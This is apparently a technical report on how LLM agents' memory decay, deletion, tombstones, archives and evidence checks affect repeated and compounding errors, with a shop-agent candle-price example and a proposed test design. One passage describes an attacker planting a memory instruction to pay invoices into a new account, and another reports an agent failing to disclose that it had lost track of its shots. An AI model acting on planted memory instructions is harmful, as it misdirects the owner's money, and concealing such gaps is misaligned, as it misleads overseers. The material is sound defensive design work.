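An agent that has lost the record of a mistake is likely to repeat it, because the same model tends to respond the same way to the same input. Kwon shows this with the game Battleship, in which a player fires at squares on a hidden grid. Opus 4.8 repeated an earlier shot 0.5 percent of the time when it had a record of its shots, and 91 percent of the time when it didn't. Without the record, its average fell from 6.75 to 0.38 hits a game, and it never mentioned that it couldn't tell where it had fired. Kwon ran only eight games in each condition, but the difference is large.

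Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedMemory-Bench*, measured repeated mistakes in simulated homes. The agent, a household robot, receives a history of earlier actions and then a new task that depends on something in that history. For example, the history may include a failed attempt to open a locked drawer, and the new task may offer that drawer among several places to look. Their error recurrence rate is

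error recurrence rate = (episodes with at least one avoidable mistake) / (all episodes)

A mistake counts as avoidable if the history contained what the agent needed to avoid it, even if the agent's memory no longer does. This makes the measure suitable for judging decay, since a program can't improve its score by deleting the evidence. In the shop, planning another order at $48 after April 14 would count as a repeated avoidable mistake, whether or not the correction had faded from the agent's memory.

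Gemini 3 Flash, the most successful model when given the full history as text, had an average recurrence rate of 21.3 percent across four kinds of task. EMem, Liang and colleagues' memory system, lowered GPT-5.4 mini's rate from 38.8 percent to 24.3 percent. These averages include tasks about noticing objects and tracking their movements, where a "recurrence" can mean looking in the wrong place. The 263 episodes about failed actions more closely test whether a model repeats a known error.

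| Model | Memory | Repeated a known failed action | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | full text history | 14.1% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | full text history | 17.5% | 19.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | EMem | 17.1% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | TeleMem | 37.3% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | full text history | 24.7% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | EMem | 3.0% | 47.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | full text history | 30.8% | 11.8% |
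| Mistral Small 3.1 | EMem | 3.8% | 54.8% |

None of these memories fades. Models with the full text history still repeated a failed action in 14 to 31 percent of episodes, even though the history included the failed attempt, so keeping a record of an error doesn't guarantee that the agent will act on it. EMem nearly eliminated this repetition for Qwen and Mistral but made almost no difference for GPT-5.4 mini. A low repetition rate also doesn't always mean that an agent performs well. InternVL3-8B, a small open model, repeated only 10.3 percent of failed actions but completed only 5.3 percent of the tasks.

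TeleMem, another memory system, shows that an up-to-date memory can still be poor at preventing repeated mistakes. When objects had moved, GPT-5.4 mini with TeleMem had a success rate of 72.0 percent, the highest of any system in the comparison. When an action was known to have failed, it repeated that action more than twice as often with TeleMem as with the plain text history.

In EMem, the program overwrites an object's old location when the object moves, but actions and their results, including failures, go into a separate append-only store. When Liang and colleagues switched off this second store, success after failed actions fell from 44.1 to 27.4 percent, while success with moved objects fell only from 58.1 to 54.6 percent. This supports letting the shop's agent overwrite current prices but not a separate list of mistakes.

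### Storing an entry without using it

The mildest remedy is to down-rank entries instead of deleting them, as Oblivion does. This suits entries that are merely unused, but not ones the agent has identified as false, because a question about candles still matches the false $48 note just as closely.

Known errors belong in an archive that the agent doesn't read by default. RD-Forget, the memory described in *What Should an Agent Forget?* (Li and Li, 2026), keeps its full history in such an archive. For each question, a language model picks out the relevant facts and labels each one with a subject, a relation and a scope, such as "candles, price per case, this supplier". If two facts have the same label and one replaces the other, the program links the old fact to the new one and keeps the old one out of the answer. A question about the past can make the old fact available again.

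Li and Li tested the design with GPT-5.6 Luna on 264 questions about conversations, updated knowledge and chains of changing facts. Accuracy fell by 23 to 33 percentage points when they left replaced facts in use, but by only 2.6 to 9.0 points when they hid replaced facts and didn't let them return. The size of these effects is uncertain, because each change could also alter which facts the model picked out, and the same model family graded the answers in two of the three question sets. A fixed text-matching rule graded the third set, where accuracy fell by 23 and 9 points respectively.

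The drawback is that a language model must go through the stored history for every question. RD-Forget limits the selected facts to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), but the history itself keeps growing. A shop could save money by filing each fact once, when the agent writes it, and opening the archive only for questions about the past. But Li and Li found that accuracy fell by 12 to 18 points when the model had to organize the memory before seeing the question.

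RD-Forget's links record that one value replaced another, but an archive of mistakes also needs to show whether the old value was ever true. The supplier's old price of $84 was true until June, and the $48 price was never true. If the archive marks both as "replaced" and the owner asks what candles cost in March, the agent could answer $48. A designer should therefore use two labels, such as "outdated" and "wrong when written". Of the two, the agent should use only outdated entries to answer questions about the past, and should retrieve entries that were wrong when written only for questions about its mistakes.

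### Links between entries and a log outside the agent

The owner needs links between entries to find everything that depends on the $48 price. Each entry can list the identifiers of the entries and documents that the agent used to write it. The order plan then points to the price note, and the price note points to the invoice. A program can follow the links backward from a suspicious plan to its source, or forward from a known error to the entries based on it. EMem already does part of this. When it turns several corrections into a general rule, it stores the identifiers of the events that support the rule.

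A similarity search can't reliably replace these links. In one of Kwon's tests, a stored conversation mentioned the correct purchases once and the wrong total many times, so a search for the purchases kept missing them. The model recovered the right answer only 9 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent when a short note listed the purchases. An invoice that the agent read once would be equally hard to find in a memory full of plans based on the misreading.

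Links take little storage, but it is hard to decide which entries to link. An agent may retrieve ten entries and use only two. If the program links all ten, one false price will make a large part of the memory suspect. If it asks the model which entries it used, the model may leave some out. Most shops are safer with too many links, because a person can dismiss a false alarm but can't investigate a connection that nobody recorded. Links also break if the program deletes the entries they point to, so they work best with an archive.

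A log that the agent can't edit provides further protection. Lam and colleagues pair an editable memory, which the agent uses for everyday reasoning, with an append-only log of raw observations. At regular intervals, a program replays the log and corrects the editable memory. If each update adds at most ε of error and corrections happen every N updates, the accumulated error stays below about N·ε, plus any error the correction leaves. Without corrections, it can reach T·ε after T updates. For example, correcting every 50 updates reduces the limit after 1,000 updates to about a twentieth of the limit without corrections.

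This argument is conceptual, and Lam and colleagues report no experiments. It depends on the log containing the invoice itself, which a program has to save there before the agent reads it. If the log holds only the agent's reading of the invoice, replaying it will restore the $48 price. The log should also record which memory entries the agent retrieved and what it did next, so the owner can reconstruct a decision after those entries have faded. The shop has to pay for more storage, secure a second copy of its sensitive data, and accept slower responses if a program checks each update before saving it.

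### A tombstone for the candle price

When a program removes a false entry from the agent's working memory, it can leave a *tombstone*, a short record of what it removed, when and why. For the candle price, the tombstone might look like this.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Removed | price per case of candles from this supplier |
| Written and removed | March 3; April 14 |
| Reason | wrong when written; two digits of the invoice price swapped |
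| Correct value | $84, from the supplier's invoice of March 3 |
| Based on the removed entry | order plan of March 10 and shelf-space note of April 10, both withdrawn |
| Next time | check that price times quantity equals the invoice total |
| Original entry | archive, item 412 |

The tombstone leaves out the $48 figure because repeating a false claim could revive it. Kwon's results suggest that this risk depends on the model. When a short memory contained the list of purchases and the wrong total, Llama 3.1 8B recovered the right answer 95 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent when the wrong total was absent. With a fuller memory that also included the false pens subtotal, its accuracy was only 61 percent. Sonnet and Opus scored 100 percent with the wrong total in the short memory, and Grok scored 100 percent with the fuller one. These memories didn't mark the false figures as false,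 as a tombstone would, so the risk may be smaller in practice, but nobody appears to have tested this directly.

Summarizing a tombstone could cause more trouble, because it could bring back the false claim. Lam and colleagues illustrate how repeated rewriting might turn "I like mild spicy food" into "loves very spicy food". The same process could shorten "the price was not $48" to "price: $48". The program should therefore exempt tombstones from summarizing and merging as well as from decay.

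If the tombstone leaves out the false figure, the agent won't recognize a copy of the error when it finds $48 in another note. A program can take the figure from the archive and search the memory for it. If the owner wants the agent to do the search itself, the tombstone can include the figure in a separate field labeled "false value", preferably only after the owner has tested this with the model in use.

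Models also differ in whether they act on such markers. Kwon tested a similar marker on memories containing only part of a shopping list. Without it, Opus added up the remaining items and gave the result as the full total in all 96 trials. When one line stated how many of the original items remained, Opus pointed out the gap or declined to answer in 94 of 96 trials. Llama 3.1 8B pointed out the gap in only 6 of 96. For a weak model, a program should enforce the tombstone, for example by blocking any order that uses a withdrawn price.

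A tombstone has to remain until every entry based on the one it replaces is gone, and should stay for as long as the agent could repeat the mistake. Tombstones take up little storage, but each one that reaches the context window takes space from other information. Writing one for every faded entry would refill the memory with notes about forgotten trivia. Designers can reserve them for known errors and for missing facts that the agent would otherwise not know to look up.

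### When to erase the record too

Some information should be erased completely. If an employee leaves the shop and asks the owner to erase her health data, the archived copy of her latex allergy entry should be erased too, because in a design like Li and Li's, a question about the past can bring an old entry back into the prompt. The tombstone should record only the date and that a program erased a health entry on request, without her name or the allergy. Links between notes help locate the other notes that mention the allergy.

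Content planted by an attacker is also dangerous if the agent can still retrieve it. For example, an attacker might get the shop's agent to store an instruction to pay all invoices into a new bank account. Investigators may need the exact text, so the owner should keep a copy where the agent can't retrieve it. The tombstone in the agent's memory can include a warning about the source without quoting the instruction. Any program that rebuilds the memory from a log, as Lam and colleagues propose, must skip planted and erased items, or it will restore them.

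The law can require records as well as erasure. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), these high-risk duties now start on December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. An agent that only orders candles probably isn't high-risk, but one that decides whom to hire or dismiss generally is. Its owner can't let the required logs be deleted when the agent's memories are.

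## Tying deletion to evidence

Archives, links and tombstones limit the harm from a bad deletion. A designer can also make bad deletions rarer by using age only to decide when to check an entry, and evidence to decide whether to remove it. Age is a reasonable basis for scheduling checks because older entries are more likely to be stale. The methods below check entries against different things, and each method fails when its check is poor.

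### Looking an entry up when it expires

The simplest change to a decay rule is to replace deletion with a lookup. When the candle price's retention reaches the cut-off, the program marks the entry "check before use". The next time the agent needs the price, it asks the supplier and then confirms or replaces the entry. Waiting for the next use takes fewer lookups than checking every entry as it expires. Checking at expiry, a shop with 2,000 recorded prices and a four-week limit would need 500 lookups a week, even if the agent used only forty of the prices.

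StateWise, Peng and colleagues' system for coding agents, checks entries before any action that changes something outside the agent. It works in four steps.

1. The program removes or changes one retrieved record, keeps everything else fixed, and has the agent plan again. If the planned action changes, it depends on that record.
2. The program examines the record's scope, source and age, along with any conflicting evidence. If doubt remains, it reads the current state of the environment, or asks the developer a specific question when only a person can know the answer. It then classes the record as valid, defective or unresolved.
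3. A verified value replaces a defective one. The old value and the evidence against it stay on file.
4. The agent plans again, and the program checks the new action against safety rules and permissions. If the action fails, or a record it needs is still unresolved, the agent stops.

In the tests with one corrupted record, this raised correct outcomes from 38.7 to 93.3 percent and eliminated unsafe actions. The 93.3 percent includes tasks where the right outcome was to stop, so it isn't a completion rate. Without StateWise, the agent reached 80.7 percent even with a correct record, so the extra checking and planning must do more than restore the record.

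StateWise needs a lot of preparation because, for each tool, a developer has to list which parts of an action depend on memory and supply a read-only check for each kind of fact. Every record the program tests in the first step also adds a round of planning.

That first step could miss an error that has already compounded. If the program removes the $48 candle price, the agent can still work out $48 from the order plan. The new order would be the same, so the price note would seem not to matter. When the test is inconclusive, StateWise also checks records with a strong recorded link to the action, which partly guards against this problem. A designer could also remove an entry together with everything derived from it.

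When nothing can settle a doubtful entry, StateWise stops the action. A failed lookup isn't evidence that the entry is false, so the program should keep the entry and block only the actions that depend on it. Stopping can also do harm, so if the shop is out of candles and the supplier doesn't answer, the owner might let the agent order one case at an unconfirmed price, but not twenty.

### Checking an entry each time the agent reuses it

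Some entries are procedures, which the agent can judge by their results. Mi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Darwinian Memory*, built such a memory for agents that operate phone apps. Each entry is a short sequence of taps and typing for one step, such as saving a recording, stored with its starting condition and goal. When a new step matches an entry, the agent usually replays the sequence. Occasionally it works out the step afresh, and a shorter successful sequence replaces the old one. A language model checks the result of each replay, and the system deletes an entry after its third failure.

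The program also prunes entries with a low survival score:

S = [ln(1 + n) + v] × 1/(1 + exp(β(t − h))) × 1/(1 + γK)

Here n is the number of reuses, v is a bonus for new entries, t is the time since the last retrieval, h is a half-life that grows with use, K is the number of failures, and β sets how steeply the score falls with age. With γ at 1, as in the experiments, the first failure halves the score. Heavy use can still outweigh failure. If two entries are equally recent and neither has the bonus, one with ten reuses and two failures scores 0.80, while one with a single reuse and no failures scores 0.69.

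Mi and colleagues model the store as a balance of flows. New entries arrive whenever the agent works something out afresh, and a share p of them are flawed. Each time the agent reuses a flawed entry, the check removes it with probability d. Each time it reuses a good entry, the check wrongly removes it with probability w. When arrivals and removals balance for both kinds,

flawed entries / good entries = p/(1 − p) × w/d

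Suppose that in each round, a check removes 80 percent of the flawed entries in memory and 5 percent of the good ones, and then a fixed number of new entries is added, 30 percent of them flawed. The flawed share of memory eventually settles at 2.6 percent. If the check removes only 20 percent of flawed entries, the share settles at 9.7 percent. If it removes good and flawed entries at the same rate, the share settles at 30 percent, the same as among new entries.

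The formula overstates how well checking entries on reuse works, because it assumes a balance between arrivals and removals that is hard to reach. With removal rates of 80 and 5 percent, the two match only if the agent reuses an entry on about 94 percent of its steps. In the experiments, stored sequences supplied 30 to 36 percent of actions in later rounds. Checking on reuse does little to clean a store that the agent mostly adds to. If the agent reuses entries on a third of its steps and nothing else removes any, then at the same removal rates the store keeps growing, and about 23 percent of it is flawed instead of 2.6 percent.

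The argument for waiting until the third failure has a similar problem, because the wait also keeps flawed entries longer. Mi and colleagues reason that it protects good entries, since three false alarms are far less likely than one, but failures accumulate over an entry's whole life. At the rates above, a good entry collects three false alarms after 60 reuses on average, and a flawed entry collects three failures after about four. Both last three times as long as they would if the program deleted them at the first failure, so the ratio of flawed to good entries doesn't improve. If the check catches only 20 percent of errors, the agent replays a flawed sequence fifteen times on average before the program deletes it.

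This checker probably misses errors. It is instructed to trust the agent's account of what it did and to assume success unless the final screenshot clearly contradicts it. This is a reasonable way to avoid false alarms, but an order placed at the wrong price ends on the same confirmation page as one placed at the right price, so the screenshot would not reveal the mistake.

On AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B succeeded on 66.4 percent with the full memory system and 41.0 percent in its best round without it. When Mi and colleagues switched off pruning, success fell to 39.2 percent. Deletion helped much more here than in Xiong and colleagues' study, but the pruning score combines use, age and failures, and nobody has tested the three separately. Matching entries by goal alone, without the starting condition, reduced success even more, to 29.7 percent.

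A designer can sensibly combine this method with ordinary fading, because checks on reuse miss entries the agent doesn't use, and fading removes those entries.

### Short lives for rules, long lives for records

An *abstraction* is a rule, summary or lesson that the agent inferred from records of what happened. Most decay rules keep abstractions longer than the records behind them. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) argues for keeping the records longer than the abstractions, for a reason that applies to any attempt to correct an agent by deleting a faulty rule.

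Suppose the shop's agent infers that tea sells only from the top shelf. It puts all the tea there for two months and records every sale. The owner notices that the rule is baseless and deletes it. The next time the agent reviews its records, it finds that every packet of tea it sold came from the top shelf, and it infers the same rule again. The records are accurate, but because the agent was following the rule when it made them, they contain no sale that could contradict it.

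Wang and colleagues call this "error reproduction". In their analysis, deleting a rule leaves untouched both the records of actions taken under it and any later rules inferred from those records. They break down the chance that a faulty rule returns into three factors:

chance of return ≥ q × α × η

Here q is the chance that the agent draws its new lesson from records made under a faulty rule, α is the chance that the new lesson is then faulty, and η is the chance that the program stores that faulty lesson. If these are 50, 40 and 50 percent, a faulty rule returns at least 10 percent of the times the agent writes a lesson. The program can stop faulty rules from returning this way by excluding the affected records, which requires knowing which rules the agent had in view when it made each record, or by rejecting every faulty lesson, which requires a very good check.

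Wang and colleagues have suggestive evidence that this happens in practice. They flagged a rule if tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings, rules descended from a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged, by up to 55 percentage points. However, an agent may retrieve certain rules mainly for hard tasks, and the paper doesn't report how many rules were in each group.

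Their alternative, Anti-Persistence, never stores a rule at all. It works as follows.

1. The program keeps a record of each task, what the agent did and whether it succeeded. A separate log notes what kind of guidance the agent had.
2. For a new task, the program finds up to ten similar attempts in the log. It compares four options: raw records with no added guidance, action patterns drawn from successes, a plan drawn from successes, or warnings drawn from failures.
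3. It picks the option with the highest score, which is the option's average result plus 0.5 × √(ln N / m). N is the number of similar attempts and m is how many of them used that option. An option used in two of ten attempts gets a bonus of 0.54, and one used in four gets 0.38, so the program keeps trying neglected options. Options that need an extra model call lose 0.05 from each result.
4. It retrieves up to five records that suit the option, and a language model writes the guidance from them.
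5. The agent does the task. The program saves the record and discards the guidance.

Anti-Persistence uses fading only in the third step, where a result's weight halves about every 350 log entries. The task records themselves don't fade. With this half-life, the open model Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded on 96.0 percent of household tasks, compared with 88.7 percent without fading and 87.3 percent with faster fading.

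The table compares Anti-Persistence with three memories that keep records, rules or both. Each figure is the percentage of new tasks completed after ten rounds of learning, averaged over three runs. The tasks are text simulations of household chores, online shopping and school science experiments.

| Model | Tasks | Records only | Rules only | Both | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | household | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
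| Llama-4-Scout | shopping | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout | science | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | household | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | shopping | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | science | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | household | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | shopping | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
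| Gemma-4-31B | science | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |

Anti-Persistence averaged 59.9 percent, compared with 53.5 for records only and about 49 for the other two. On science tasks with Gemma, it scored lower than the memory with both, though its own results there varied a lot between runs. On household tasks with Gemma, it scored 97.3 percent, compared with 98.0 for Reflexion, an agent that writes reflections on its failed attempts. Anti-Persistence averaged 9.3 model calls per task, slightly fewer than the other memories, including records only at 9.5.

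Adding stored rules to the records lowered success in seven of the nine settings. In a more direct test, the agent wrote guidance for each task as usual, and the guidance was either discarded or stored. Storing it cut Llama's success rate from 54.7 to 26.7 percent on household tasks and from 46.3 to 34.0 percent on shopping tasks. Qwen's success rate fell by only 3.3 and 6.7 points, respectively.

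Two small studies in the appendix help explain why stored rules do harm. In one, Qwen attempted 30 tasks involving everyday apps and succeeded on 23 percent with no rules, 40 percent with correct rules and 20 percent with incorrect ones. The drop with incorrect rules amounts to about one task. In the other, GPT-5.5 screened each new rule before the program stored it. Screening raised the success rate of a rules-only memory on shopping tasks from 38.7 to 46.0 percent. But when Wang and colleagues permanently added the screened rules to Anti-Persistence, its success rate fell from 56.0 to 44.0 percent. Even rules that pass a check may do harm when the agent applies them to tasks they don't fit.

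Discarding rules doesn't fully prevent errors from recurring. A rule that the agent used once still shapes the record of that task, so a later lesson drawn from that record can contain the same mistake. In the shop, the agent would have to sell tea from another shelf to get a fresh observation.

A designer who prefers to keep an existing decay scheme can apply the same principle by giving abstractions a short, fixed lifetime that use doesn't extend, while keeping the records behind them permanently. When the agent needs an abstraction that has expired, it writes it again from the records. This approach uses more storage and loses the benefit of rules that were reliable.

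### Linking each lesson to its source

An agent that keeps lessons needs a way to check them. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines 355 cases in which an agent with memory failed a task it had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model judged the cause of each failure.

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| The entry was wrong | 70 |
| The entry was valid, but not for this task | 41 |
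| The agent misused a valid entry | 45 |
| The agent followed one entry when memory held a better one | 28 |
| No link to memory | 171 |

Wrong entries caused only a fifth of these failures, so most of the failures would still occur even with a perfect rule for deleting false entries. Deleting valid entries that the agent misapplied would lose information it needs elsewhere.

WikiTrace, Lee and colleagues' memory system, links each lesson to a summary of why the original attempt succeeded or failed, and to the full record of that attempt. The agent starts with all the lessons. It is instructed to open a lesson's source when the lesson lacks detail, comes from a failed attempt or conflicts with another lesson, and whenever an action fails. In an example from another memory system, one lesson was that a household task was finished once an object stood beside a lit lamp. The record of the original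 attempt contradicted this, so an agent that opened it could have caught the error.

Over eight sets of tasks, the agent scored 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the lessons and their linked sources. With only the lessons, it failed 6.5 percent of the tasks it could normally solve, compared with 4.5 percent when it also had the sources. Failures caused by wrong or misapplied lessons fell from 26 to 13. Lee and colleagues credit access to the sources for the improvement, but only the agents with sources were also told to question a lesson.

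The test favored evidence links in one respect, because Lee and colleagues collected all the source records from an agent without memory, so no faulty lesson could have shaped them. In a store that the agent keeps writing to, the record behind the rule about tea would seem to support that rule. Links work best when they lead to something the agent didn't produce, such as an invoice.

WikiTrace never deletes or updates a lesson, and it puts every lesson in the prompt. That won't work for a memory with thousands of lessons. Down-ranking unused lessons would keep the prompt short without breaking the links.

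### When the filter makes mistakes

Many memory systems have a component that compares entries to identify outdated ones. This ties deletion to evidence, but how well it does so depends on the component's accuracy. Vinayaka's tests, in which wrong labels turned a gain into a loss, give a rough idea of how accurate the component has to be.

Removal stopped helping when label accuracy fell below about 76 percent for GPT-4o-mini, 67 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 69 percent for a larger Claude Sonnet model. These figures aren't safe thresholds, because two filters with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. A filter that is 90 percent accurate but tends to remove the one entry that answers the question is worse than a less accurate one that keeps too much.

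An ordinary memory system can do worse than no filtering at all. On 102 of Vinayaka's questions, Mem0 scored 48.0 percent, compared with 57.8 percent for a prompt that listed every entry and 74.5 percent for a perfect filter. Mem0 also does its own searching, so its filter may not be the only cause of its lower score.

Vinayaka proposes testing the filter before using it. He introduced labeling errors at six rates and split 204 questions in half. At each rate, he turned the filter on only if it did better than keeping everything when tested on the first half, then measured accuracy on the second half. This procedure used the filter at error rates up to 20 percent and kept everything at 30 percent and above. Its accuracy averaged 65.5 percent, compared with 64.1 percent for always filtering and 56.9 percent for never filtering. Making the best choice at every rate would have averaged 66.2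 percent.

The gain over always filtering is small because half of the cases had fairly accurate labels. The procedure helps more when the designer doesn't know how accurate a filter is. It needs about a hundred questions that resemble the agent's real work and have known answers, and the designer should repeat it when the model or the kind of content changes. If no such questions are available, Vinayaka recommends keeping every entry and leaving off the labels.

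### Agreement is not evidence

When no outside check is available, an agent may trust entries that agree with one another. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the store. Their agent repeatedly drew some records at random from an append-only store, answered a question from them and saved its answer as a new record.

When 90 percent of the records were false at the start, the store ended up mostly false in 173 of 220 runs. In 39 runs, the model disregarded enough of the false records that the false share fell below about 31 percent. The other 8 runs ended between these two groups. The store therefore sometimes recovered without any deletion, because the agent added enough correct answers to dilute the errors.

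Chen and colleagues then added a filter that admitted a new record only if it was consistent with the store. The false share rose to 0.993 for every model, almost the highest value the store could reach, because the filter rejected correct answers that conflicted with the false majority. In the candle example, the same filter would reject the corrected price of $84 because it conflicts with three entries based on $48.

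Labeling records with their source made no difference unless the label indicated whether a record was true. A more capable model didn't solve the problem either, and stores written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended up mostly false in all 20 runs. A model's own knowledge helped somewhat. When all the retrieved records were false, models copied the falsehood 71 percent of the time on the real-world facts they knew least well and 41 percent on those they knew best. A language model doesn't know what a local supplier charges, so the shop's rate is probably closer to 71 percent.

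The exact rates won't carry over to most agents, because this agent drew records at random. When Chen and colleagues retrieved records by similarity instead, the share of runs that ended up mostly false changed by 50 percentage points. But the reason the filter failed doesn't depend on how the agent searches, because a filter that rewards agreement will always favor whichever claim most records contain.

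Agreement over time is no better. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong et al., 2026) studies agents that rewrite a summary of their progress after every action. It points out that a claim can survive from one summary to the next simply because each is based on the last, and it traces a run in which false claims persisted after the agent had seen evidence against them.

Several decay rules keep entries longer because of this kind of agreement. SuperLocalMemory strengthens entries with more confirmations, the graph memory of Rusu and colleagues refreshes an item when the agent repeats it, and FadeMem slows the decay of entries it has merged. Each would be safer if it counted independent sources instead of entries. The candle price, the order plan and the note about shelf space all come from one reading of one invoice, so they would count as a single source. Merging them in FadeMem would then not slow the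 decay of the false price.

Counting sources requires a link from each entry to whatever it came from. If the same model reads the same invoice twice, the two readings should count as one source, since the model may misread it the same way both times. A second invoice or an answer from the supplier counts as another source.

Chen and colleagues also found that the number of verified records mattered less than when they entered the store, and that the first few steps usually determined the direction a store took. A designer who can run only a limited number of checks should therefore probably run many of them while the memory is new, before the agent has built on its early entries.

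### Choosing a method

The right method depends mainly on what the agent can check an entry against.

- **Facts a program can look up, such as prices or file settings:** let expiry trigger a lookup before the next use, and archive the old value when it turns out to be wrong.
- **Facts only a person knows, such as a preference or a promise:** keep the entry, ask before an action that depends on it, and stop if nobody can answer and a mistake would be costly.
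- **Procedures whose failure is easy to see:** check the result of each reuse and delete after repeated failures. Use ordinary fading for procedures that the agent no longer uses.
- **Procedures that can fail without any visible sign:** check a sample of results against an outside source, because the agent's own report of success isn't enough.
- **Rules and lessons:** write them afresh from the records for each task. If that costs too much, link each one to its source and let the agent open the source when in doubt.
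- **Records of what happened:** don't let them expire while any rule depends on them, and note which rules the agent was following at the time.
- **Conflicting versions of a fact:** remove the older version from the prompt only if the filter beats keeping everything on questions with known answers.
- **Entries that nothing can check:** keep them with their dates and lower their rank if space is short. Don't let repetition by the agent strengthen them.

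## Testing a fading memory before relying on it

The studies described earlier don't directly test whether fading reduces compounding, but a team can test this on its own agent. The team needs a simulated workplace, facts whose true values it controls, and a clock it can move forward.

### Building the test

1. Write 140 facts about an invented business, such as prices, deadlines and staff rules, and keep the true values in a file that the agent can't read. A model can't know invented values from its training. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the false value differed from the true one by a single digit, so it was plausible but easy to trace.

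2. Give the agent 100 facts that stay true. Plant 20 that are wrong when written, like $48 for $84, and change the world during the run so that another 20 go stale. Half of each group should come up every week and the rest only once or twice. Change which facts are false from run to run, so that the result doesn't depend on a few odd ones.

3. Arrange the tasks as Mishra and Mishra did. Some sessions introduce a fact, some revise it, later ones require it, and others need nothing from memory. Count a task as a success only if the agent completes it in the session that tests it. In early trials, some of their agents paid refunds as soon as they heard about them, so the later memory test would have passed without any memory.

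4. Let the agent save plans, summaries and conclusions as it would in real use. Log everything it retrieves and writes, with links from each new entry to the entries behind it. Keep the full text of its answers so that the team can correct a scoring error without repeating the runs.

5. Use one simulated clock for the world, the decay rule and the date that the agent sees. Cover 26 weeks, with weekends, a two-week closure and some facts that the agent needs after 60 days of disuse.

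6. Put test questions to a copy of the memory, because searching the live one could refresh the entries that the team wants to watch fade.

### Five ways to remove entries

Each version of the test starts with the same memory and gets the same tasks. In every version except the first, a program cuts the memory to a fixed size once per simulated week.

| Arm | What the program removes | Compare with | What the difference shows |
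|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | nothing | – | – |
| Random | entries drawn by lot | no removal | the effect of a smaller store |
| Age | the oldest entries | random | whether old entries are worse than average |
| Disuse | entries unused for longest | random | whether unused entries are worse than average |
| Evidence | entries that failed a check, then others by lot | random | what the checks add |

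The most important control is removing the same number of entries at random. Suppose a store has 1,000 entries, 250 of them false, and a decay rule cuts it to 400, of which 100 are false. The rule has removed 150 false entries, but removing 600 entries at random would remove about as many, because about a quarter of them would be false. A smaller store can also change the agent's results by leaving less clutter in its searches. Only the difference between decay and random removal shows whether the rule's selection of entries helped. Xiong and colleagues had no random-removal arm, so they couldn't separate the effect of that selection from the effect of a smaller store.

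The comparison works only if the arms that remove entries all keep the same number. If the decay rule uses a fixed cut-off, the team can run it first, record the store's size after each deletion, and match the other arms to those sizes. If the rule only lowers an entry's rank, the arms should put the same number of entries into the prompt.

Besides choosing better deletions, the evidence arm can gain a fresh observation from each check. A sixth arm can separate these effects by making the same checks and saving the results, but removing entries at random. Repeating the no-removal and disuse arms with the agent unable to write its own entries would also test for compounding. If false entries multiply only when the agent can write, compounding is the cause.

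### What to measure

- **False share of the store:** the number of false entries divided by the number of all entries. Report both numbers, since an agent can lower the share by saving hundreds of trivial true notes.
- **Lifetime of a planted error:** the number of days until no retrievable entry states the error or depends on it. If the false candle price is gone but the order plan remains, the error is still alive. An error planted on the first day that outlasts the test has a lifetime of at least 182 days.
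- **True facts still retrievable:** how many of the 100 true facts the search returns when a task needs them. A fact that is in the store but never reaches the agent doesn't count.
- **Repeated mistakes:** the error recurrence rate defined earlier.
- **Task success:** the share of tasks that leave the simulated business in the right state.

The team should also record whether the agent used what it retrieved. In one set of Mishra and Mishra's tests on updated facts, the search returned the latest value 55 times, but the agent acted on it only 30 times. Better retention wouldn't have fixed the other 25 cases.

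A model's answers may not reveal a false belief. In *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied cases where past experience misleads a model in a new setting, and found that monitoring its answers often failed to detect the problem. They instead read the model's internal activations, which companies that sell access to a model rarely provide. A team without access to activations can still inspect the agent's memory store.

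### Scoring outdated answers

Most memory tests check whether the right fact appears in an answer. They would give full marks to "a case costs $96, or perhaps $84", even though the second price is out of date. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, introduced *Forgetting-Aware Memory Accuracy* (FAMA) to penalize such answers:

FAMA = max(0, P − λ·(1 − F))

P is the fraction of required current facts that the answer contains, and F is the fraction of outdated facts that it omits. The weight λ is the share of the question's criteria that concern outdated facts. If the candle question has one criterion for the current price and one for the outdated price, λ is 0.5. An answer of "$96" then scores 1, an answer that gives both prices scores 0.5, and "$84" scores 0.

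"I don't know" also scores 0, although it's much safer than a wrong price. A team testing decay should therefore also report P and F separately, as is done in *TRACE* (2026), a study of memory in groups of agents. The team also needs a rule for outdated facts, because "it was $84 until June" is a good answer to a question about the past. The grading instructions in *PACMI* (2026), which tests for the reuse of outdated memories, count an old fact as an error only if the answer presents it as current.

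Uddin and colleagues applied FAMA to simulated conversations with ten invented users over a week, a month and a quarter. The maximum score across three kinds of task was 300 points. The penalty for outdated facts averaged 18.2 points for six memory systems after a week and 29.5 after a quarter. For four language models that read the conversations directly, the penalty fell from 32.6 to 17.8 points because the older conversations no longer fitted in the context window. A decay rule could also reduce its penalty simply by losing the history.

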